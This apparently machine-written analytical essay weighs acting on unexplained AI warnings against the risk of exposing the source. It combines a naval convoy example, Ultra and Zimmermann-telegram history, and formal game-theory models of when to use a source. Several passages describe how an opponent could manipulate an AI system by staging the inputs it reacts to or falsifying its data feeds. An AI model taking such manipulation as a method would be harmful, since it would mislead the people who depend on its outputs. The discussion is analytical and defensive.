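# Acting on unexplained AI outputs when action may expose the source

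## What the decision is and what can be exposed

Anyone who holds secret information has to choose between using it now and keeping it for later. Intelligence services face this choice when they break an enemy's codes, because the enemy will change them after seeing an action that makes sense only if someone has read his messages. When software makes predictions or recommendations without giving reasons, the person who has to act also cannot tell whether the information is any good.

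Suppose a naval staff runs an AI system on radio intercepts, satellite pictures, port records and weather reports. One evening the system warns that submarines will attack a certain convoy during the night. It gives no reasons that the staff can check, so the warning is an unexplained output. Most of the system's earlier warnings have come true. The staff can send the convoy by a longer route, but then the submarines will wait for a convoy that never comes, and their headquarters may wonder why.

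The staff does not know whether to believe the warning or, separately, whether using it is worth the risk of exposing the source. A storm warning from the same system would raise only the question of belief, because a storm does not react when ships change course. If the staff had a stolen copy of the submarines' orders instead, it would only have to decide whether to risk using it.

### A rule for acting

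Both questions enter one inequality. The staff should act if

qB − (1 − q)L > E.

Here q is the system's reliability, the share of its outputs of this kind that prove correct. B is the benefit of acting when the output is right, and L is the loss from acting when it is wrong. E is the exposure loss, the future value that the staff loses on average because using the source now may reveal it. B, L and E are all measured relative to leaving the convoy on its course. The left side is the expected gain tonight, and the right side is the expected later loss from using the source tonight.

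Suppose B is 100, for the ships and cargo saved, and L is 50, for the delay, the fuel and the chance that the longer route is worse. At a reliability of 0.95, the left side is 95 − 2.5 = 92.5. At 0.6, it is 60 − 20 = 40. If E is 60, the staff should turn the convoy at 0.95 but not at 0.6. The threshold for q is (E + L)/(B + L) = 110/150, or about 0.73. If the threat were a storm, with no enemy watching, E would be zero and the threshold would fall to 1/3. A system that is usually right would meet that threshold but might not meet the one for submarines.

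The reliability needed to justify the turn depends on the stakes. If the convoy carried an army and B were 1,000, any reliability above about 0.1 would justify the turn, so the staff would not need an exact figure. If E were 100 or more and B were 100, no level of reliability would justify it. The staff's knowledge of its system matters most between these extremes.

E also depends on q, although the example holds E at 60. Losing a source that is right six times in ten does less harm than losing one that is right nineteen times in twenty, so the true E for the poorer system might be 30, in which case the staff should act on that system's output too. A staff that overrates its system will be too ready to believe it and too anxious to protect it. The first error favors acting and the second favors holding back, but they may not cancel. Estimating E requires a model of the source's future uses,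 and estimating q requires tests or a long record.

Either may be unavailable to the person who has to decide. Thom Hawkins, a project officer for AI with the US Army, pointed out in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that reliability is hard to gauge when the same input can produce different outputs. He also reported a soldier's prediction that he would get "punched in the face" if he told his commander to adopt a plan because the computer recommended it.

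Asking the system for its reasons may not help. In *Alien Oracles*, an essay by a professor at the US Army War College and an officer at Army Cyber Command, Hill and Blair (2025) argue that an advanced system can give a plausible account of its advice that bears little resemblance to the computation behind it, and that commanders under time pressure could not tell a valid account from a fabricated one. They also argue that the more original the advice is, the less of it a human will understand. They base this on game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that experts at first took for a mistake. This is thin support for a claim about war, because Go has fixed rules and a program can test a strange move by playing itself millions of times, while a military staff cannot run enough convoys to test advice that way.

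The harm from believing a wrong output can be much worse than a night's delay. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to intercepts and public data led analysts to think it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. In a case like that, L includes a confrontation with China. With L at 1,000 and B still at 100, the staff would need a reliability above 0.9 even if exposure did no harm.

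### What an action can give away

An opponent who notices the convoy's turn might learn any of several things, some more damaging than others. He might work out which data the staff collects, such as traffic on a particular radio network or photographs of a particular quay. He would then silence the network or roof over the quay, and the system would lose that feed but still have the others.

He might instead learn that a system exists that can assemble a forecast from harmless-looking scraps of information. He would then have no single leak to close, but he may start to treat all his routine traffic as revealing, or build a similar system himself.

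The most damaging thing an opponent can learn is the pattern the system reacts to. Suppose it issues a warning when tankers leave a certain port, which they do two days before the submarines sail. An opponent who finds this out can change the habit, or he can exploit it by sending out tankers when he plans no attack and holding them back when he does. The system then keeps issuing warnings and the staff keeps trusting them. If reliability falls to 0.2, each use is worth 20 − 40 = −20 in the units of the example, before subtracting any loss from exposure. If a source stops producing warnings, its owner loses at most its future value, but he can lose more if an opponent learns to manipulate it.

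Britain deceived German intelligence in the Second World War by controlling its spies. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, described this in a Cambridge talk, *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993). The British read the ciphers of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, and so knew of each spy before he landed. They turned some of the captured spies, sent false reports in their names, and read the Abwehr's reaction. An attacker could deceive an AI system through its data rather than through spies. Homeland Security Newswire notes that such systems generally do better with more data, so their owners have a reason to mix secret feeds with commercial and public ones, and this also gives an opponent more places to plant something false.

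Radar engineers have studied how much an observer can infer from actions alone. In *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), one side knows its own position and observes how the other side responds. It uses those responses to estimate what the other side believes, then uses the estimated beliefs to work out how accurate the other side's sensor is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies this kind of inference to defence, since whoever knows the sensor's abilities can predict its owner's next moves and prepare for them.

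Both works use the same notation. The true state at step k is x_k, the sensor's readings up to then are y_1, …, y_k, and the sensor owner's belief is the distribution π_k = p(x_k | y_1, …, y_k). The watcher sees an action a_k but not the readings or the belief, and he has a model of how probable each action is given each belief. In the convoy case, the watcher is the submarine headquarters, x is the position of its own boats, and a is the convoy's course.

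*Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (2020) considers what the watcher can learn about the owner's beliefs and sensor from the owner's actions. If the actions do not depend on the beliefs, he can hardly hope to learn anything about the sensor. If they do, he still needs some knowledge of the owner's preferences to pin the beliefs down. When he knows the owner's costs and constraints, and the owner minimises expected cost, he can work out the full set of beliefs that fit each action. If the actions also vary freely along a continuous scale, he can recover the beliefs exactly under a further technical condition.

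A yes-or-no choice reveals less. An opponent who knew that B was 100 and L was 50, and thought that the staff gave no weight to exposure, would learn from the convoy's turn only that the staff put the chance of an attack above a third. Repeated choices reveal more, because he can compare them with what his boats were doing each time. The watcher in these models already knows there is a sensor to investigate, whereas real commanders must first become convinced that one exists. The German command in the Second World War suspected more than once that the Allies were reading its ciphers, but dismissed the idea each time.

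### Ultra

Ultra was the Allied name for intelligence from broken high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War. The most important was the German Enigma, an electromechanical cipher machine that the army, navy, air force, secret service and railways each used with their own keys. At one point about fifty Enigma keys were in use at once, and they changed every day. Bletchley Park also read the teleprinter ciphers between Berlin and its senior commanders, and an Italian machine cipher that carried shipping messages. In a lecture, Hinsley (1992) dated Ultra's real contribution from the spring of 1941. He later wrote that the output of Enigma and teleprinter decrypts rose from 30,000 a month to 90,000.

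British rules normally limited Ultra to the generals and air officers commanding armies and air forces, their personal representatives, and their senior intelligence and operations staff. The War Department in Washington accepted these rules for American recipients in June 1943. Recipients had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it. When a commander wanted a subordinate unit to act on the information, he had to turn it into an ordinary order, which could never contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed.

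The rules explained that if a captured paper, a prisoner's remark or an ill-considered action led the enemy to suspect the source, the Allies would probably lose it for good on every front. A "momentary tactical advantage" therefore did not justify any risk. The U.S. Navy's *Control of Dissemination and Use of Communication Intelligence* (1943) was slightly looser. It called such an advantage "seldom" worth the risk and conceded that this kind of intelligence has no value unless someone uses it properly. In terms of the inequality, the British rule put E above any merely tactical B, while the American order left room to compare them.

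The fear had a basis in experience. The U-boats switched to a four-wheel Enigma in February 1942, and Bletchley could not read it until December. When the boats returned to the North Atlantic convoy routes that autumn, Allied shipping losses rose steeply. George Marshall, chief of staff of the U.S. Army, described another case in a secret letter of September 1944 to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president. Marshall wanted to keep Dewey from exposing American codebreaking in a campaign dispute over Pearl Harbor. Agents of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American spy agency, had searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. The Japanese then changed their military attaché code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

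Suspicion did not always end that way. The Germans held inquiries from time to time, and the Italians warned them that their ciphers might be open, but each time they decided that the machines were safe. Hinsley put this down partly to Allied precautions and partly to German confidence in the machines, which he thought was nearly justified. He estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. The estimate depends on how the war would have gone without Ultra, and he warned his audience that it was speculative. Even a tenth of that time would make exposing the source a very large loss.

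### A decrypted message and a machine's inference

The 1943 rules for commanders stated that Ultra "can be regarded as reliable". The people who gave this assurance could examine the decrypts, which were messages between German officers. Translators could read them, analysts could compare them with the previous day's traffic, and both knew each message's cipher and age. They could also tell what was missing. In the spring of 1942, the decrypts gave a month's notice that Rommel would attack in North Africa but contained nothing about his plan.

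Many officers who acted on Ultra had none of this. A US Army study of Ultra in the field, now in the NSA's records, describes a fighter wing in Normandy whose intelligence officer did not know about Ultra. A captured pilot had said that his unit flew from near a town called Essay. The officer knew of no airfield there but knew of one at Lessay, and he recommended bombing it at once. At the headquarters above, the officer in charge of Ultra remembered a decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay, and another source of the same kind had shown that the Lessay airfield was ploughed up. The wing was advised not to bomb Lessay. Reconnaissance aircraft then photographed the right area, and the next day's raid hit three airfields that were in use.

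For the wing, that advice was as unexplained as the convoy warning, but the reason for it existed one headquarters up, in words that another person could read and dispute. With an opaque system, one whose users and often makers cannot follow its path from input to output, there may be no such explanation anywhere. Systems vary in how opaque they are. Hawkins quotes the researcher Sam Bowman's view that, as of early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily lay out what knowledge or reasoning a language model was using. By contrast, anyone can understand how a program that simply flags ships with their transponders off works.

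Protecting a source is also harder when no one can trace how an output was reached. The 1943 agreement told officers to keep Ultra out of reports that drew on ordinary intelligence and, if they could not avoid mixing the two, to handle the whole report as Ultra. Officers could follow this rule because they knew the source of each sentence. But if an AI system is built to combine its feeds and one of them is a secret intercept, any output may rest on that intercept. Staff who cannot find out whether it does must either guard every output as if it did or accept that some routine order will reveal the intercept.

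Cover, a false but believable explanation for an action, has the same problem. An aircraft flown over the submarines beforehand can explain one turn of the convoy. But if the staff do not know that their system reacts to tankers, they cannot tell whether someone comparing a month of well-covered turns with the tankers' timetable would see that the two match.

Opacity protects the source in one way, because people can't reveal a method under interrogation if they never knew it. With a decrypt, quoting a ship's name could betray the source, and a captured officer could describe how he came by the information. But an opponent who merely suspects that the system exists can still probe it by staging tanker movements and watching what the convoys do.

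## Formal models of when to use a source

In the convoy example, E was simply given as 60. To calculate it, the staff would need to know how valuable the source will be later if it stays secret, which depends on when they would choose to use it. Formal models solve for the source's later value and when to use it together.

Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) presents an early formal model of when to use a source. Axelrod treats cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as a single problem, because anyone who uses them to surprise an opponent risks giving them away. In the model, the owner knows how important today's event is and how often more important ones tend to occur, but not when the next one will come.

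Axelrod used a die to illustrate the choice of when to use a source. The winnings he lists fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player collects $3 for every spot showing when he stops. A player who stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. One who waits for a three or better averages $8.25, the most he can earn by setting a minimum roll. One who holds out for a six loses $3 on average, because he collects $18 but needs an average of six rolls, which cost $21.

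Axelrod proved that a threshold rule of this sort is the best policy in his model, but it need not be the best in a broader class of models built on Markov processes, where the chance of each situation depends on the one before. He assumed that using the source does not change the stakes and that the owner cares only about average winnings. A commander who could lose his whole army in one bad week might reasonably use the source earlier than he would if he cared only about average winnings.

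The model also gives different results for war and peace. An enemy may replace his cipher machines for reasons unrelated to the codebreakers. If that risk is the same every year, a source is more likely in peacetime to be lost before the next important event, because such events are rarer. An owner who expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the source early, for example to mislead a rival about which weapons to buy.

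### The value of a source

The model took a simpler form in 2014, when Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied it to attacks on computer systems. Their typical source is an unknown flaw in an opponent's software, which he will repair once he notices someone exploiting it. Each period, which they take to be a year, the owner sees the current stakes and decides whether to use the source. The model needs these quantities:

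- s, the stakes, meaning the gain from using the source now;
- T, the threshold, so that the owner uses the source whenever s ≥ T;
- Pr(s ≥ T), the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period;
- G(T), the average gain from a use under that policy;
- S, the stealth, which is the probability that the source still works next period if the owner uses it now;
- P, the persistence, which is the same probability if he does not use it;
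- w, the weight of a gain next period relative to the same gain today;
- V, the value of the source to its owner before he learns the current stakes.

If the owner uses the source, he gets G(T) on average and keeps a source worth V with probability S, so his total is G(T) + wSV. If he holds back, he gets nothing now and keeps the source with probability P, for a total of wPV. Weighting the two totals by how often each occurs gives

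V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV.

V appears on both sides. Moving every term in V to the left gives

V[1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)] = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T),

and dividing by the bracket gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)].

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. Then 1 − wP is 0.28 and w(P − S) is 0.36. At a threshold of 3, the owner uses the source in four years out of six and gains an average of 4.5 per use, so V = 3/(0.28 + 0.24) = 5.77. The first column of values below comes from Axelrod and Iliev. The other two are new calculations with the same w, P and S, explained later.

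| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Value of the source | Value if the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Value if the source is right 7 times in 10 and an error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 16.41 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 17.82 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 19.23 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 20.29 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 20.00 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 15.69 | 1.32 |

The same equation yields the exposure cost. Once the owner has seen the stakes, he should use the source if s + wSV > wPV, which is the same as

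s > w(P − S)V.

The right side, E, is the extra chance of losing the source by using it, times what the source is worth, discounted by one period. Here E = 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.1. A roll of 3 exceeds E and a roll of 2 is just below it, so thresholds of 2 and 3 give almost the same value.

Persistence and stealth both make a source more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it and stealth lowers it. A persistent source will probably still be there when something important happens, so the owner can wait. If the source may be gone by next year anyway, the owner should use it on whatever comes up. A stealthy source can be used today and probably used again, so the owner has less reason to save it.

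The effect of stealth is less obvious than it looks, because stealth also raises V, and a more valuable source is a greater loss. A short argument settles it. Let H(E) be the average amount by which the stakes exceed E, counting zero whenever they fall short. Under the best policy V = wPV + H(E), and since V = E/[w(P − S)], it follows that

E(1 − wP)/[w(P − S)] = H(E).

The left side rises with E and H(E) falls, so they are equal at only one value of E. Higher persistence raises that value by shrinking the fraction that multiplies E, and higher stealth lowers it by enlarging the fraction. In Axelrod and Iliev's tables, the best threshold rises from 1 to 4 as persistence goes from 0.1 to 1, with stealth set to half of persistence. It falls from 3 to 1 as stealth goes from 0.1 to 0.8, with persistence fixed at 0.8.

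The best policy also depends on how much the stakes vary. If they are the same every period, as they roughly are for a thief with stolen credit card numbers, the owner should use the source at once and as often as he can, because waiting brings nothing better. In international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest, which Axelrod and Iliev represent by making the faces of the die worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same persistence and stealth as before, the best policy is now to wait for a face worth 8 or more, which means passing up half of all occasions, and E is about 7.3.

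Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with four cases, of which three fit. The Stuxnet worm, which disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, depended on four unknown software flaws and so had low persistence. It was also well hidden and the stakes were high, so early use was the best choice under the model. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was easy to detect, but Iran presumably thought the stakes were very high. Routine Chinese espionage against American firms made sense if the Chinese expected their methods to stop working soon or to escape notice. The exception is China's halt of rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, which Axelrod and Iliev concluded came too soon. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could have kept that advantage for years, but its customers began investing in other suppliers after the halt.

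These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because nobody measured stealth, persistence or stakes beforehand, and some combination of the three can explain almost any timing. When no combination seemed plausible, Axelrod and Iliev judged that the actor had made a mistake, not that the model had failed.

### A source that is sometimes wrong

A software flaw either works or does not, and Axelrod and Iliev left out the possibility that the source misleads its owner. An AI system that issues unexplained warnings will sometimes mislead its owner. The calculation in this part is original and extends their die example to a source that sometimes misleads.

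Suppose the source is right with probability q = 0.7. When it is right, the owner gains the stakes s, and when it is wrong he loses L = 5, whatever the stakes. His average gain from acting is 0.7s − 1.5, which is negative for a roll of 1 or 2, and only 0.6 for a 3 and 2.7 for a 6. As the last column of the table shows, the best threshold rises from 3 to 4 and the value of the source falls from 5.77 to about 2.2.

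The exposure cost falls too, to 0.36 × 2.17, or about 0.78. Acting is worthwhile when 0.7s − 1.5 > 0.78, which means s > 3.26. The lower exposure cost favors acting more often, but the losses from error outweigh it, so the owner acts less often. If errors caused no losses, the gain from each use and the exposure cost would both shrink by three-tenths, and the threshold would stay at 3.

A staff that wrongly thinks its source is infallible will act on a 3 or better and earn 2.12, only about 3 percent less than the best policy, because its excess trust in the source and its excess caution about exposing it nearly cancel. A staff that discovers the true reliability but keeps using the old exposure cost of 2.08 does much worse. It will act only when 0.7s − 1.5 exceeds 2.08, which requires a six, and earn 1.32.

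The cancellation depends on the size of the loss. If an error means a loss of 15, the source is not worth using even on a six, and a staff that believes the source is infallible will lose 1.73 on average.

The calculation also assumes that a mistaken action exposes the source as much as a correct one. The enemy may learn nothing from a convoy that turns away from an empty stretch of sea. If wrong actions carried no extra risk, the source would be worth about 2.5 and the threshold would still be 4. But if the enemy staged the tanker movements to see what the convoy would do, he learns more from the false alarm than from a correct warning.

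### An opponent who keeps count

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, stealth is the same for every use of a source. Real opponents remember past incidents, so they may dismiss one lucky convoy but become suspicious after five.

Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, includes this in a model based on a laboratory game devised by Lee. In each round, an informed player can either act on what he knows and succeed, earning 1, or pretend ignorance and fail, earning nothing. His opponent thinks he is guessing with some unknown chance of being right, and she revises her estimate of that chance after every round. If her estimate exceeds a limit c, she breaks off contact for good, as a navy does when it replaces a cipher.

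Her opinion at the start is a Beta(α, β) distribution. It works as if she remembered α earlier successes and β earlier failures. After n_s more successes and n_f more failures, her estimate of his chance is

(α + n_s)/(α + β + n_s + n_f).

If α = 1, β = 10 and c = 1/4, her estimate begins at 1/11, or 0.09. One success raises it to 2/12 and a second to 3/13, or 0.23, which is still under the limit. A third would raise it to 4/14, or 0.29, and she would leave. He would still collect 1 for that last success, so he has to decide whether it is worth ending the game.

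To keep the game going, he must fail on purpose. Two failures lower her estimate to 3/15, and the next success raises it to 4/16, which is at the limit but not over it. After that, he needs three failures before each safe success. A player who never wants the game to end therefore acts on about one chance in four.

Whether he should do so depends on the weight w that he puts on the next round (Wang writes δ). In the third round he can either take a payoff of 1 and end the game, or fail twice, succeed once safely, and end the game with another success. The second plan is worth w² + w³, which exceeds 1 when w is above about 0.755. Once he is at the limit, another safe success takes three failures, so waiting is worth w³ + w⁴, which exceeds 1 when w is above about 0.819. A player with w below the first cut-off therefore takes the third success at once. If w is between the two cut-offs, he fails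 twice, succeeds twice more and ends the game, and if w is above the second, he plays forever. At w = 0.9 the endless game is worth 3.81, against 2.71 for three quick successes.

Wang proves the general result for limits of the form c = 1/(m + 1). The cut-offs are z_(m−k) and z_m, where z_n solves x^n + x^(n+1) = 1 and k is the remainder when β is divided by m. Here m is 3 and k is 1. The printed theorem misprints z_(m−k) as z_(n−k) in one place. The cut-offs rise as the opponent becomes more suspicious. At c = 1/10 the upper cut-off is about 0.93.

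This model leaves out persistence, but one can add it by multiplying w by P, because a gain next round counts only if the source still works then. With Axelrod and Iliev's figures, wP is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below both cut-offs. A player who looked patient at 0.9 should therefore take his third success and accept losing the source. Wang suggests an extension of this kind, based on universities that require yearly password changes in case someone has been secretly using another person's password.

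An unreliable system has a slight advantage here because some of its failures are genuine. To succeed in one round in four, a staff whose system is right seven times in ten could act on about 36 percent of its outputs, compared with 25 percent if the system were always right. Acting on the wrong outputs would help hide the source but would also cause losses.

The model's weak point is its opponent, who only counts successes. Under the endless policy, successes arrive exactly every fourth round. Real guesses would not be so regular, and Wang concedes that the opponent would probably notice. The opponent's Beta distribution also gives no weight to the possibility that he is right every time because he reads her messages, which a suspicious cipher officer would consider first. Every success also earns the same, so the model does not cover saving the source for a more important occasion.

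### An opponent who suspects deception

*Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models an opponent who knows he may be overheard and can mislead the listener. In each period a Target learns which of two equally likely situations holds and sends a message that a Spy may or may not be able to read. Sending a false message lowers the Target's payoff by an amount here called d. He also loses if the Spy acts boldly in the right direction. A Spy who cannot read the messages always takes the middle course, so any bold act proves to the Target that the Spy can read them.

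The Target's suspicion is the probability he gives to being overheard. If it is at most d, lying is not worthwhile, so he sends only true messages and a listening Spy strikes at once. At higher suspicion, the Target mixes in some false messages. The Spy may then wait, because each period without a strike makes the Target less suspicious and more honest.

When d is 0.2, both sides weight the next period at 0.9, and suspicion starts at 0.52, the formulas give a first period in which 93 percent of the messages are true and a listening Spy strikes with probability 0.45. If nothing happens, suspicion falls to 0.37, the share of true messages rises to 96 percent, and a listening Spy strikes with probability 0.58. If nothing happens again, suspicion falls to 0.20, the Target stops lying, and a listening Spy strikes for certain. A listening Spy stays quiet through the first two periods about 23 percent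 of the time, so a Target who has seen no reaction by then cannot conclude that nobody is listening.

After the strike, the Target knows about the source, and only 60 percent of his messages are true from then on. The Spy can still gain from them, but in each period he gains only 4 percent of what he would if the Target always told the truth. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, by contrast, an exposed source is worth nothing.

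The 60 percent figure matters more for an AI system than the 4 percent figure. In this model, reliability depends on how suspicious the opponent is, and it falls just after the owner has used the source for something important. A naval staff might check its system's warnings over a quiet year, find them right 96 times in 100, and act on one in a crisis. The next warnings would come from data that the enemy had begun to falsify. Translators reading the enemy's messages might notice something odd, but a staff that receives only the warnings would not detect the change until enough of them had failed.

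Bils and colleagues' model assumes that a single bold act reveals everything, which suits a tennis player reading an opponent's serve better than it suits war. They say the assumption does not fit the breaking of Enigma and plan to relax it. A convoy can change course for many reasons, so one diversion need not expose the source. In Wang's model, suspicion grows step by step but the opponent is naive, while in Bils and colleagues' model the opponent is shrewd but learns everything at once. The German naval command, which repeatedly investigated whether its ciphers were safe, was somewhere between the two.

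An opponent who finds a source also has to decide whether to shut it down. bin Oslan and Johnson (2024), in *Spies in a Barrel*, study that decision for two states that spy on each other while otherwise benefiting from normal relations. The *Journal of Theoretical Politics* has since published the work as *Spies in a barrel* (2025), in print in April 2026. An officer chooses how hard to spy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this effort is also his chance of detection. When the host government detects him, it learns how much he has been taking and can expose him, which ends the spying and the good relations on both sides. Or it can look away and keep a benefit, here called a. With w as the weight on the next period, the most spying it will tolerate is

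x* = a(1 − w)/[w(1 − a)].

With a = 0.4 and w = 0.6, x* is 0.444. Spying at that level indefinitely is worth 0.444/0.4 = 1.11 to the officer, while going all out once gains him 1, so he keeps to the limit. At w = 0.7 the host tolerates only 0.29, which is worth 0.95 to the officer in the long run, so he goes all out and relations break down. Patience makes restraint harder here, whereas in Wang's model it makes restraint worthwhile. A patient host gives more weight to the future harm from spying, so it tolerates too little for the officer to gain from holding back.

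Public opinion can also change the outcome. If each government incurs a penalty of 0.1 when its own spies are found out, the host's tolerance in the first case drops from 0.44 to 0.35, and the officer no longer accepts it.

The result applies to rivals that trade with each other. In a war there are no good relations to preserve, so a is close to zero and the model predicts that the host will tolerate no spying. Even then, an opponent may leave a source in place and use it to pass on falsehoods, as the British did with the German spies they had turned, and the model does not include that option.

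### What nobody can measure

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory objected that Axelrod and Iliev's model could not guide a real decision. They call its threshold "an immeasurable quantity", and say that stakes are poorly defined and that people in a polarized government will treat every situation as high stakes. They also argue that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's, which they do not in the model, and that the model leaves out the harm that follows discovery, such as the damage to relations with Germany when the bugging of Angela Merkel's phone came to light.

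The last complaint is only partly fair. Axelrod and Iliev discuss the escape of the Stuxnet code and say that the owner should count such consequences in G(T), but they do not show how. One way is to subtract the expected loss from the extra risk that each use creates. If exposure through use brings a loss of 5 on top of the loss of the source, this subtracts a further 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 from each use in the die example. The best threshold then rises from 3 to 4, and the value of the source falls to about 3.5. The objection about timing is stronger, because crises build over days or weeks, and a staff that sees one coming knows more about next week's stakes than the die example assumes.

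In Paulson and Griffin's own model, the owner chooses when to deploy a weapon, which produces gains until the target discovers it and losses afterwards. If gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best choice is always to deploy at once or never. A small difference can change which of these is best. With a gain of 5 per period, a weight of 0.9 and stealth of 0.4, the best choice under their equation is immediate use if the loss per period after discovery is 0.9, and never using the weapon if it is 1.

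Paulson and Griffin also ran 10,000 simulations of ten steps each, in which the gains changed at random. The best moment was usually the last when the gains moved by 5 at each step, but usually near the start when they moved by 50. The simulation picks the best moment of each run after the run is over, which no commander can do, so it does not support their inference that uncertainty favors early use. That inference would be important if it held, since Axelrod and Iliev's skewed stakes favor waiting.

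Axelrod and Iliev's model still requires estimates of persistence and stealth. They think analysts could make these from history, but they leave the method to future work. For software flaws, they cite evidence that outsiders independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which puts persistence at about 0.98 or 0.99 a year. They also cite an average of 312 days before anyone noticed an attack through an unknown flaw. If discovery were equally likely on every day, stealth would be about 0.31 a year. In the die example, these two figures give a threshold of 4. The stealth figure is uncertain because the average leaves out attacks that nobody has found.

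Researchers can count hundreds of browser flaws, but only a few broken ciphers and hardly any forecasting systems whose exposure is documented. An owner may not even learn that he has lost his source, since an opponent who finds it gains by hiding the discovery. Wang's limit c and the starting opinion behind it exist only in the opponent's mind, so British officers setting their rules in 1943 could not have known how much more evidence would shake German confidence in Enigma.

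Rough estimates of stealth may be good enough when the stakes vary little. In the first column of the table, any threshold from 1 to 4 gives a value within 6 percent of the best. With the doubling stakes, an owner who always uses the source gets 19 percent less than the best value, and one who waits for the top face gets 23 percent less. The frequency of very large events therefore matters more than the exact stealth, and it is harder to estimate because such events are rare. Axelrod thought leaders may also be most overconfident about what their opponents will do when the stakes become large.

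Reliability is harder to measure than it looks, because a staff can cleanly compare warnings with what happened only when it ignored them. If a convoy turns in response to a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or it may have been true and the turn may have saved the ships.

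## Wartime records of intelligence used behind a cover story

During a war, neither side can tell how much evidence would make the other give up a cipher. Afterwards, historians can sometimes read the other side's files. German inquiries into leaks survive from both world wars, and they record which clues the investigators noticed and why they blamed the wrong cause.

### The Zimmermann telegram

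In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent secret instructions to his envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to let its submarines sink ships without restriction. If that brought the United States into the war, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance, with money and Germany's consent to reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

The British had cut Germany's transatlantic cable on the first day of the war, so the message travelled over the American government's line. On 16 January the German foreign office gave the coded text to the American ambassador in Berlin, told him it dealt with the Allies' reply to President Wilson, and asked him to forward it. The State Department delivered it to the German embassy in Washington three days later. The legation in Mexico did not have the newer code, so the embassy deciphered the message, put it into an older code, number 13040,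 and telegraphed it on.

Room 40, the British Admiralty's codebreaking office, was reading American diplomatic traffic and soon had most of the Zimmermann telegram. The British wanted to show it to the Americans, but according to *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, they first had to find a way to hide Room 40 from the Germans and keep the Americans from learning that Britain read their cables. Their text also had gaps, which might make the Americans doubt it was genuine.

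Admiral Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, dealt with these problems by getting a second copy of the telegram. A contact in the Mexico City telegraph office supplied the version sent on from Washington. Room 40 had already worked out most of code 13040, which this version used, so it could fill the gaps in its reading of the message. The copy also bore the date and heading added by the Washington embassy, which would lead the Germans to look for a leak in Mexico and gave the British an explanation to give the Americans. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, a US Navy history newsletter, adds that the British bribed the telegraph employee and were prepared to "sacrifice" the older code, whose exposure would do them less harm than exposure of the source they were protecting.

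The British held the telegram back for more than two weeks, hoping that the submarine campaign alone would bring the United States into the war. When it did not, they gave the text to Walter Page, the American ambassador in London, on 22 February. Page accepted the Mexican story. American officials then retrieved the embassy's coded telegram from the Western Union office in Washington and sent it to London, where a member of the American embassy deciphered it with keys from Room 40. Wilson could therefore say truthfully that his own people had obtained and deciphered it.

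The newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March, and about five weeks later the United States declared war. According to the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article, submarine warfare would probably have brought the United States into the war eventually, but the telegram hastened its entry.

The German inquiry, dated 4 April 1917, considered whether the Americans had broken the newer code or code 13040, or whether someone had betrayed the text. The published version was dated 19 January. The investigator reasoned that if the Americans had read the message in the newer code, they would have printed 16 January, the date it left Berlin. So far, Hall's copy had drawn suspicion away from the newer code.

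The investigator then asked whether the Americans could have reconstructed code 13040 from old messages. He thought it improbable, because a code reconstructed that way would have left gaps in the published text, and there were none. Even "Arizona", which took four code groups to spell, appeared in full. The British had filled the gaps to convince the Americans, which also misled the Germans.

He thought that if the Americans had stolen the code book instead, they would have printed the serial number, the order to the envoy to decipher the message himself, and the ambassador's signature, all of which would have proved the telegram genuine. He also thought they would have published other telegrams in the same code, such as those about equipment for a wireless station in Mexico. Because they had not, he concluded that they could not read them. His worst error was to assume that an enemy with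 a source would use all of it.

That left treason, but the investigator did not think the traitor was in Mexico, where the cover story pointed. The legation there had burned the coded texts and scattered the ashes. It had also received a second, more damaging telegram, which ordered the envoy to start talks at once, and nobody had published that one. So he turned to the embassy in Washington, where twelve officials could open the cabinet that held the deciphered telegram and almost all of them had at some time been alone with it. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state, had told the Senate that explaining how he got the telegram would endanger lives, and the investigator took this as support for a traitor.

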